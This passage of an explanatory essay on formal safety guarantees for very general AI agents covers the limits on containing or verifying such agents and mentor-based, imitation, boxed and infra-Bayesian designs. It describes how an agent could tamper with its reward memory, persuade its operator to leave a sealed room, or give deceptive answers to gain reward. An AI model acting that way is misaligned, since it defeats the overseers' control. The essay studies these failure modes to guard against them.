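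Designers can avoid the result by not requiring asymptotic optimality. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, since it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable and illustrate it with a simpler agent that can choose between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown turn and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will never give a reward. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile, because this raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it on turn 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to about 99 per cent. Trying it again would then bring the expected reward below 0.46, so the agent never tries it again.

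If the second action starts to give a higher reward on turn 1,000, this agent will receive half the reward it could have received from then on. A designer who wants an agent to avoid unknown dangers has to accept that it will also miss some unknown opportunities. Cohen and colleagues reduce this loss by letting a mentor do the exploring.

### Programs that nobody can check

People may also be unable to check whether an agent is safe. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Never harms a human" is true of some programs and not others, so Rice's theorem applies to it if someone can define it exactly.

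*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will harm people. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program eventually stops. Someone could write a new program that runs the given one in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people only if the original stopped, so checking the new program for harm would reveal whether the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no algorithm could contain such a machine by blocking it whenever it was going to do harm and letting it run otherwise.

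The theorem is about a single checker for all programs, whereas a developer needs a proof about one program:

$$\text{Impossible: a checker } C \text{ with } C(p)=\text{yes}\iff p\text{ is safe, for every program }p$$

$$\text{Possible: one program } p_0 \text{ and a proof that } p_0 \text{ is safe}$$

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this point a month after the paper came out. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, even though people can prove particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem. Anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints one line of text and stops. Engineers have also proved that the code of an entire operating system meets its specification.

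Even a general checker is possible if it may answer "don't know". It could search for a proof that a program is safe and approve the program only if it finds one in the time allowed. It would fail to approve many safe programs, including some very useful ones, but it would never approve a dangerous one. Alfonseca and colleagues mention accepting a small rate of wrong answers instead.

The assumption that the machine can simulate any program is less decisive than it looks. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that a system that did run them would hardly seem intelligent, since most are useless. People can still prove some properties of a machine that runs arbitrary programs. For example, a machine whose only connection to the world is a printer with no symbol but 1 will never print a 0, whatever it calculates.

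Newer versions of the objection try to close these gaps. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable statements that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. If this means that people can't predict anything about such a system, the printer is a counterexample. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, addresses the reply that real computers are finite, so someone could in principle check all their states. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no procedure can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. He concludes that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably, even over the class of all finite hardware. But that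 class includes machines of every size, and a developer has only one machine. His result also doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", because such a checker isn't complete.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose building safe ones instead. They would start from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, so every system built this way would also be proven to have it.

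The first example of such a property is that a program always stops. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation in each layer, so any network with a finite number of layers stops. Once a system is certain to stop, people could check every input of *L* bits, but this would take 2<sup>*L*</sup> runs, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100-bit inputs. A filter is more practical. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system instead gives a prepared answer that the judge is known to accept. The combined system can then never give an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network produces.

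This design moves the difficulty into the judge, which has to recognise every unacceptable output. Someone has to specify the judge, as with the set *A*(*h*) of acceptable actions. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable but doesn't ensure it. They also warn that when developers run a language model repeatedly as an agent, the whole system may never stop even though each step does. A judge that approves single outputs also hasn't approved their combined effect. A counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps ensures that the system stops, but it doesn't solve this second problem.

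Researchers still dispute whether a useful superintelligence could belong to a class of programs that people can verify. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt it, because formal verification works only for narrow classes of program, such as those that schedule trains, and they think problems like epidemics and poverty need broader programs. Computability theory doesn't settle this question. CSER's comparison with ordinary engineering is weaker for today's models than for hand-written code, because training produces a network that nobody designed to be easy to prove things about. This is a very large obstacle to verification, but it is practical rather than theoretical.

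### Good plans that take too long to find

An agent might have all the evidence it needs and still not have time to work out what to do. Kosoy points out that when there are traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, no matter how few hypotheses there are. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, such as the hardest scheduling puzzles, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

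A medical example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a drug will save a patient unless the patient has one of 30 rare conditions, in which case it is fatal. An AI can choose from 100 tests, each of which detects some of the conditions, but it has time to run only 20 before the patient dies. It needs to know whether some set of 20 tests would rule out all 30 conditions. There are only 31 hypotheses, and none of them involves chance, but there are about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> ways to choose the tests. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard in general. If mistakes were reversible, the AI could give the drug and see what happened.

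NP-hardness only means that no efficient method is likely to solve *every* version of a problem, so AIXI Labs thinks requiring efficiency in the worst case is too restrictive. In the medical example, one shortcut is to keep choosing the test that rules out the most remaining conditions, and this often works well. Kosoy also sees room for algorithms that come within a known factor of the best plan, though she lists it as an open question whether the problem is even harder than NP-hardness implies. But if a patient has time for only 20 tests and the best plan needs all 20, a shortcut that needs 25 will not finish in time.

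The result is about acting *well*, and acting safely can be much easier. An AI can quickly check whether the tests done so far have ruled out all 30 conditions. If it never gives the drug until all 30 are ruled out, it will never kill anyone with the drug, even if it plans its tests badly. It may still lose patients whom a better planner would have saved, so the rule doesn't prevent every irreversible harm.

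Kosoy hopes to let the agent learn about its own calculations as well as the world. An agent rarely does irreversible damage by running a program on its own computer, so if it survives long enough, it could experiment freely with ways of planning and then use the best ones where mistakes matter.

Designers can also make planning easier by giving the agent simpler hypotheses. Efficient methods exist for environments with few states and no traps. But such hypotheses are far too simple to describe the real world, so none of them will be true. Learning theorists call this kind of problem nonrealizable. A guarantee that holds in every environment the agent considers doesn't then cover the one it is in. One remedy is a bound that allows some extra regret per turn, depending on how far the true environment is from the nearest hypothesis. If the allowance were 0.01, the agent could keep losing 1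 per cent of the maximum reward for as long as it ran. Such a bound is of little use if the whole 1 per cent might come from one disaster.

### What developers can still ask for

The table pairs each impossible demand with a weaker one that these results leave open. Researchers have not met all of the weaker demands.

| Demand | Obstacle | Weaker demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret in every computable environment | With two opposite traps, some regret is at least half the horizon | Low regret compared with policies that use only actions the agent can discover to be safe |
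| Fast learning in every simple environment without traps | An *n*-bit password takes on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts | Fast learning of everything except random details |
| Eventual optimality in every computable environment | The agent has to try everything, including what may destroy it | Good average performance, or performance at least as good as a mentor's |
| A checker that is right about every program | Rice's theorem | A checker that may answer "don't know", or a system built from parts with proofs |
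| An efficient way to find the best plan when there are traps | NP-hardness | Quick checks that rule out particular irreversible actions |

The impossible demands all require an agent or a checker to succeed everywhere without help. Each weaker demand either sets a lower standard or relies on something people must provide, such as a first safe action, a trustworthy mentor or a definition of harm. The objection therefore shows that no single agent can learn to act nearly optimally in every computable world, but it leaves open whether a useful system can be safe in every situation it will meet.

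The exploration theorem gives the robustness argument some support. It applies to any agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and Cohen and colleagues proved it by studying agents at that level of generality. In a theory without traps, asymptotic optimality would have looked like a reasonable goal.

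## Guarantees that have been proved for very general agents

Theorists have proved several safety results for agents almost as general as AIXI. The impossibility proofs don't apply to these agents because each has something those proofs leave out, such as a mentor to consult or a sealed room to work in. Most of the results assume that one of the agent's initial hypotheses describes its environment completely and correctly. One line of work requires only a hypothesis that is correct about the part of the environment it describes.

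### Pessimism with a mentor

If designers could list every bad outcome, they could program an agent to avoid them all. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for the more realistic case in which they can't. Its hypotheses are world models, which can cover every computable environment, including those with traps. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy that people know to be safe. In each turn, the agent does the following:

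1. It updates the probability of each world model by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by probability and keeps them, from the top down, until their total probability exceeds a cut-off β.
3. It values each policy by the lowest reward it expects under any model it has kept, and finds the policy for which this value is highest.
4. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and works out how much reward that mentor would earn in that world.
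5. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's figure beats its own by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero. Otherwise it acts by itself.

The earlier example with environments E1, E2 and E3 shows how much depends on the cut-off. Their probabilities were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps E1 and E2, which together have a probability of 0.99, and drops E3. Policy A's lowest reward is then 1 and policy B's is 0.4, so the agent picks A and risks the disaster. With β = 0.995, it keeps all three environments, A's lowest reward is −50, and it picks B. (The theorems require rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling these rewards wouldn't change either choice.)

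The agent keeps E3 only if β is at least 0.99. Its safety therefore depends on the cut-off, because considering the worst case doesn't protect against an environment the agent has already dropped. Its safety also depends on the probability the designers give E3. If that had been 0.4 per cent, the agent would have dropped E3 even with β = 0.995.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about any event *X* that has not yet happened:

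$$P(\text{the agent itself ever causes }X\text{ for the first time})\le\frac{1-\beta}{c_X\,w(\mu)}$$

Here *w*(μ) is the starting probability of the true environment μ. The proof uses a variant of μ that is identical until *X* happens and then never gives reward again. *c<sub>X</sub>* is the variant's probability divided by that of μ. The two make the same predictions until *X* happens, so no evidence before then can change this ratio. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the variant, any plan that causes *X* has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

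The agent's hypotheses only have to include the variant, and nobody has to define *X* or even think of it. The hypotheses include the variant if they contain every world model up to some level of computational complexity and a program within that limit could detect *X*. A small set of hypotheses would probably leave out most such variants. The breadth of the hypotheses therefore extends the guarantee to unforeseen events, which is some support for studying very general agents.

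Keeping the risk low requires an extreme cut-off. If *c<sub>X</sub>* and *w*(μ) were both one in a thousand, keeping the risk to 1 per cent would require β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers could let the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true environment has a much higher probability when the agent takes over. This would not raise *c<sub>X</sub>*, which stays the same until *X* happens.

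The agent is also useful, at least in the long run. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the expected future reward from its own policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. They don't bound how long this takes, and no computer could run the agent with a rich set of hypotheses.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the mentor completing something the agent has prepared. Suppose heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more often. Cohen and Hutter prove that an observer will eventually become 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen if the mentor made them all. With a high enough cut-off, the safety theorem implies that the mentor will usually make the choice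 that finally convinces the observer. If the outcome were a catastrophe instead, people would have to trust the mentor even in situations the agent had created.

### Imitation that asks for help

A simpler way to use a trusted person is to copy them. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so the imitator gets a fresh start after a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. In its setting, the demonstrator may behave randomly and respond to the whole history of interaction.

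The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. In each turn, it keeps a model only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

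Suppose a driving agent meets an unfamiliar obstacle and has two equally probable models of its human demonstrator.

| Action | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 | Probability that the imitator does it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Swerve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | 0.3 |

If model 1 is correct, the demonstrator never accelerates here, and neither does the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and accelerate 15 per cent of the time.

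Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often, and that it probably never drops the true model. Write θ<sub>t</sub> for the probability of asking in turn *t*, |*A*| for the number of actions, and *w* for the starting probability of the true model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),\qquad P(\text{the true model is always kept})\ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

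A smaller α is safer but requires more help. Making α ten times smaller divides the maximum chance of dropping the true model by ten, but multiplies the limit on how much the agent asks for help by a thousand.

Their final theorem says that whatever the demonstrator would almost never bring about stays unlikely when the imitator acts instead. If a bad event has a tiny probability *p* under the demonstrator over *t* turns, then its probability under the imitator, while the true model is kept, is at most roughly

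$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln 1/p)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

This limit goes to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. In a generous case with 100 turns, two actions, *w* = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the limit drops below 1 only when *p* is smaller than about 10<sup>−9,000</sup>.

For short runs, a direct argument gives a much better limit. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It may also ask the demonstrator, who might then choose that action. In the driving example, the total probability of swerving is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, instead of 0.1. Each action is therefore at most twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting alone, and an event that takes 100 turns is at most 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, times as likely. If the demonstrator would cause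 the event with a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>, its probability under the imitator is at most about 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the demonstrator would never cause it, the imitator won't either.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency, where the imitator had about half a million candidate models of an employee who recommends restaurants. Clients left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 turns, in which about 12,300 recommendations were due, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The true model was among the candidates, so this experiment checks that the method works as designed.

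That assumption is the main weakness, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. No computer model of a human demonstrator is likely to be exactly right. Designers also have to choose α without knowing *w*. The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action.

### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers usually want a system that does better than an imitator. They often train a language model by rewarding it for good answers and penalising it for departing from a base model that has learned to predict human text. If people would almost never write something, the penalty should keep the trained model from writing it too. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how the penalty can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator.

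The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence a policy's actions would give, on average, that they came from that policy rather than the base model *b*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

In the driving example, the averaging imitator accelerates with probability 0.15, so a policy that always accelerates has a divergence from it of ln(1/0.15), or about 1.9. A limit of 2 on divergence from the imitator would therefore permit this policy. But if model 1 is correct, the human never accelerates, and the policy's divergence from the human is infinite.

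Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is general for an imitator that uses a universal prior. Let *X* be a simple event that has never happened before. For every hypothesis about how the humans behave, the prior also contains a twin that behaves identically until *X* happens and maximises reward afterwards. The twin's program is only slightly longer, and no past behaviour counts against it. After *X*, the imitator must therefore give some probability to a complete change of behaviour, and an optimiser can exploit this. With the divergence in bits, there is a policy π with almost the highest possible value whose divergence from the imitator ξ satisfies

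$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le K(U)+K(X)+K(n)+d$$

*K* is the length of the shortest program, *U* is what the optimiser maximises, *n* is a number needed in the search for such a policy, and *d* is a small constant. The limit doesn't depend on how safely the humans behaved. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

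They looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a trained agent based on the same model played the teacher. The agent was rewarded according to how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. When the agent's total divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats (natural-logarithm units) per conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies scored a neutral 0.5. Silence was unlikely under the base model at first but likely to continue once it had begun, so most of the penalty came at the start. Another model rated the untrained base model's conversations better than the agent's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons, and in 84.7 per cent when the limit was 10.

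The experiment shows that an optimiser can amplify a simple pattern to which the base model assigns low probability, even if people would hardly ever behave that way. It covers a few training runs in one artificial task and doesn't show an advanced system seizing control of its reward. The researchers also note that they didn't confirm the theory's claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple.

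Cohen and colleagues remedy this by measuring a policy's divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. If the imitator keeps the true model of the human, it gives every action a probability no higher than the human's. The policy's divergence from the human is then no more than its divergence from the imitator. In the driving example, a policy that ever accelerates has an infinite divergence from the imitator. No one yet knows how to approximate such an imitator with a practical language model. Cohen and colleagues think a group of models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out a possibility that matters.

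### A boxed agent with a short horizon

An agent may be safer if power over the world would bring it no reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent called BoMAI, short for boxed myopic artificial intelligence, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes:

1. The operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. The agent decides whether to explore, with a probability that is higher the more it expects to learn. If it explores, a human mentor chooses all its actions in that episode.
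3. Otherwise, it takes the world model it finds most probable and plans to maximise its reward before the episode ends.
4. In each turn, it shows the operator some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward.
5. If anyone opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining turns earn nothing.

The agent has already received all the rewards it optimizes for by the time its actions could affect the outside world, so taking over the world would not increase them.

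But the agent has to learn this, and it might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. It could then gain by persuading the operator to leave and do something that leads to tampering with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the correct one does.

The agent's prior therefore penalises world models that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory gets a weight proportional to λ<sup>ℓ</sup>, where λ is between 0 and 1. Between episodes, the model can use unlimited memory to compute what happened outside. A model in which the agent's actions affect its current reward through the outside world has to track that world during the episode, which should take more memory. If this takes ten extra cells and λ is 0.01, the model's weight falls by a factor of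 10<sup>20</sup>.

A world model is "benign" if its rewards don't depend on such outside effects of the current episode's actions. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\lambda\to0}P(\text{from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign model})=1$$

The agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and it explores less and less.

The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The paper's evidence is that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but those programs are far simpler than an agent that models its own room and operator.

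The theorem also doesn't cover the early episodes, when the agent may still be using a dangerous model, and it assumes that no information leaks out of the room. It doesn't guarantee correct answers either, since the agent earns reward for convincing the operator. The paper treats deceptive answers as a problem that people can fix by trial and error, such as by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. That works only if they find the mistake before anyone uses the answer to do something irreversible.

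### When no hypothesis is true

The agents described so far need one of their hypotheses about the world, or about the person they copy, to be true. Kosoy thinks real agents normally face nonrealizable problems, where none of their hypotheses is true, because the world is far more complicated than they are. More evidence may not help in such cases. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 51 per cent. After 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, an agent that started undecided favours 70 per cent by more than 20 million to one. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 on heads, expecting to gain 0.10 each time but losing 0.09 on average. Further tosses tend to make it even more certain of the 70 per cent figure.

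Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed, allows a hypothesis to be a *set* of probability distributions. An agent could hold the true but incomplete hypothesis that each coin toss has at least a 40 per cent chance of heads. The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the set. A ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 on heads is therefore worth 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the agent declines it.

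*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that an agent can learn which of these partial hypotheses to rely on. In each of *T* rounds, the agent takes an action, observes the result and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis *M* assigns each action *a* a set *M*(*a*) of distributions over results. The environment may use any distribution in the set, change it every round and respond to the agent's earlier actions. For example, a household robot could have precise predictions about how objects move but only loose limits on what people will do.

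The agent's regret compares its total reward with what the best action guarantees under *M*:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,M)=\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\Big(T\max_a\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big)$$

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If one guarantees an average of 0.4 and another guarantees 0.7, an agent with low regret against both will earn about 0.7 or more.

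Appel and Kosoy's general algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It forecasts the result of each action with a kind of prediction market, which has one bettor for each hypothesis and one pessimist who profits whenever the forecasts overestimate reward.
2. It chooses its action at random, with probabilities that limit its regret if any hypothesis close to the forecast is true.
3. It observes the result and settles the bets.
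4. It drops any hypothesis that has disagreed with the forecasts for longer than a true one plausibly could.

The market's odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever. A true hypothesis would keep profiting if forecasts stayed inaccurate, and the pessimist would keep profiting if they stayed over-optimistic, so neither kind of error can last.

Kosoy had already proved a bound of this kind in 2024 for robust linear bandits, in which a list of *Z* unknown numbers determines the permitted distributions through linear equations. Her bound on regret grew with the square of *Z*, and Appel and Kosoy reduced this to *Z* itself. They also studied tasks with *T* episodes of *H* steps each, *S* possible states and *A* possible actions. There they prove a bound of

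$$\text{regret}\le\tilde{O}\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big)$$

where the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Playing a thousand times as many episodes now reduces the bound on regret per episode by a factor of about 32, instead of 10.

These bounds hold without a complete description of the world, but at least one partial description must be true. If people sometimes do things that every hypothesis rules out, the guarantee doesn't apply. Appel and Kosoy don't provide an efficient algorithm, and whether one exists for the episodic case is an open problem.

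The bounds also help little with traps, meaning mistakes that ruin all later rounds. A true hypothesis has to hold in every round, whatever happened before, so if there were traps, it would have to allow for terrible results after every action. It would then guarantee almost nothing, and an agent that had already fallen into a trap could still have low regret. The episodic tasks avoid this problem by starting afresh each time.

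In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It handles simple problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the agent has learned. They report that, in an environment whose probabilities were partly unspecified, its largest regret was lower than that of standard learning agents.

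The infra-Bayesian agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take only the closed box average $990,000, while those that take both average $11,000. The infra-Bayesian agent takes only the closed box. This matters for agents that deal with people or other AI systems, which may respond to what they expect an agent to do.

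Designers of such agents still have to decide which uncertainty to average over. In the example with E1, E2 and E3, an agent that uses the three probabilities picks policy A, but one that treats the environments as a set with no probabilities, which Aryal and colleagues call Knightian uncertainty, picks B. That choice has the same effect as the cut-off in Cohen and Hutter's agent.

### AIXI with other goals

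In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter let AIXI maximise functions of its history other than reward, since an agent may seize control of its reward. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can change its value only slightly. Without this condition there may be no optimal policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time in turn *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, and never pressing it is worth 0, then waiting one more turn to press it is always better.

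A wider choice of goals raises a question about AIXI's probabilities. Some of its programs stop producing observations, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. Theorists often interpret the missing part as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter also consider interpreting it as ignorance, so that a hypothesis ν stands for every distribution that gives each event at least the probability ν does. They then value a policy with an operation called the Choquet integral, which for a bounded goal *u* equals the worst case over this set:

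$$V(\pi)=\min_{p\,\ge\,\nu^\pi}\mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

Here ν<sup>π</sup> gives the probabilities of histories when the agent follows π. Infra-Bayesianism uses the same minimum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if all rewards are zero or more and zero is possible, taking this minimum gives the usual value of total discounted reward, as if the agent had died and earned nothing more.

The two interpretations can otherwise lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 1 per turn, while a perilous one earns 2 but has a 50 per cent chance each time of ending everything before the agent receives the reward. Each turn's reward counts half as much as the previous turn's. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 per turn from then on, because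 1 is the lowest possible reward in this example. Always choosing the perilous action is then worth 4/3. An agent that is pessimistic about rewards would choose the perilous action because it doesn't consider death.

Interpreting missing probability as ignorance rather than death has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the goal from below, another can approximate the best achievable value from below, which isn't always possible under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter don't prove a regret bound or a safety guarantee. They call their analysis exploratory and say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

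### A trusted baseline

The safety results with a mentor or demonstrator have a common form. They limit the harm an agent might do by comparing it with a baseline that people already trust:

$$P(\text{harm with the agent})\le g\big(P(\text{harm with the baseline})\big)+\delta$$

The function *g* is small when the baseline's risk is small, and δ is the chance that the agent drops a hypothesis the proof depends on. For the imitator, the baseline is the demonstrator acting alone. For Cohen and Hutter's pessimist, it is what has already happened together with what the mentor does when asked. For an infra-Bayesian agent, the baseline is the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees, rather than a level of harm. For BoMAI, it is the mentor's reward, but BoMAI's safety depends on the room and the agent's short horizon.

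With a relative guarantee, designers don't have to define harm, as they would for a guarantee over every input, but they do have to trust that the baseline avoids it. This is easier in familiar situations than in the unforeseen ones the robustness argument is about, where a human mentor may not know what is safe either. The baseline also has to be the trusted person's actual behaviour, or something provably at least as cautious. Substituting a good prediction of that behaviour can go badly wrong, as the failure of KL penalties shows.

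The closer an agent has to stay to its baseline, the less it can do that is new. Cohen and Hutter's pessimist can earn more reward than its mentor, but the more pessimistic it is, the more it avoids doing anything without precedent. Cohen and colleagues say their cautious version of the KL penalty offers a way to moderately superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not to the best possible performance. Such an agent might be a good research assistant, but it would be less suited to the job Kosoy has in mind, defending people against a superintelligence without such limits.

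## Whether such guarantees say anything

A guarantee can hold everywhere because it rules nothing out, just as the forecast "it will rain or stay dry" is correct in every climate. Critics suspect that guarantees for very general agents are like this. Every policy might satisfy such a guarantee, its content might depend on an arbitrary choice, it might apply only in the limit of infinite time, or an agent might satisfy it by doing nothing. Some well-known results about AIXI are empty, and Hutter, who proposed AIXI, helped prove this.

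### A standard that every policy meets

In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy π is Pareto optimal in a class *M* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In symbols, there is no policy π′ with

$$V(\pi',\nu)\ge V(\pi,\nu)\ \text{for every }\nu\in M\quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi',\rho)>V(\pi,\rho)\ \text{for some }\rho\in M$$

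*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result, which sounds like high praise for AIXI, but then warns that you would not want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. An agent that starts out knowing a lot about Earth will do better here, even if it does worse in worlds that have nothing to do with driving.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, meaning that no other policy is better in some environments and never worse. If policy B is better than policy A in some environment, the two must act differently after some history, where A goes left, say, and B goes right. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that goes left and nothing to an agent that goes right. B does worse than A in that environment.

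Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has them. A buddy environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so a program can compute it even if no program can compute the policy itself. It is also simple enough that Pareto optimality is trivial in much smaller classes of environments.

A policy that answers every question with "no" is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is one that does as much harm as it can. The standard is empty because a policy can make up for any number of bad results by doing better than each rival in one contrived environment. A limit on harm in each environment doesn't have this weakness. If the limit is a 1 per cent chance of disaster, an agent that exceeds it in one environment has failed, however well it does in others.

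### An agent that is afraid to learn

AIXI's average performance is also optimal, but the average depends on the universal prior, which depends on a programming language. Leike and Hutter showed how much harm a bad choice can do by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Pick any computable policy π. A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum discussion of the result, suggests printing "I am stupid" in every turn.
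2. Take an ordinary universal prior ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it no reward from then on.
3. Combine them into a new prior that gives most of its weight to ν:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is universal. It also corresponds to some programming language in which ν has a very short program.

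Suppose ε is 0.01 and the most an agent can earn is 1. AIXI then assigns a 99 per cent probability to losing all future reward if it departs from π. Its expected reward from departing is less than 0.01, even if it would otherwise earn the maximum. It therefore follows π as long as its expected reward from doing so is more than 0.01.

Experience can't correct this while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then make identical predictions and no observation changes their relative weights. The agent could only discover that the threat is false by ignoring it. Its operators could try to make π unrewarding, but the commenter points out that if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward could keep the agent printing "I am stupid".

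Such an agent can do worse than chance. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the matching prior also averages one third, while tossing a coin would average one half. The threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about its next reward. But the problem applies to Bayesian learners in general if designers can weight the hypotheses however they like. One exception is a class of worlds with no traps, provided the agent plans further and further ahead.

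Some readers in the forum discussion thought AIXI's caution was sensible because an agent that is probably one mistake away from hell should be careful. Others replied that nothing the agent has seen makes hell probable, and that the probability comes entirely from the choice of language.

### Why a constant isn't small enough

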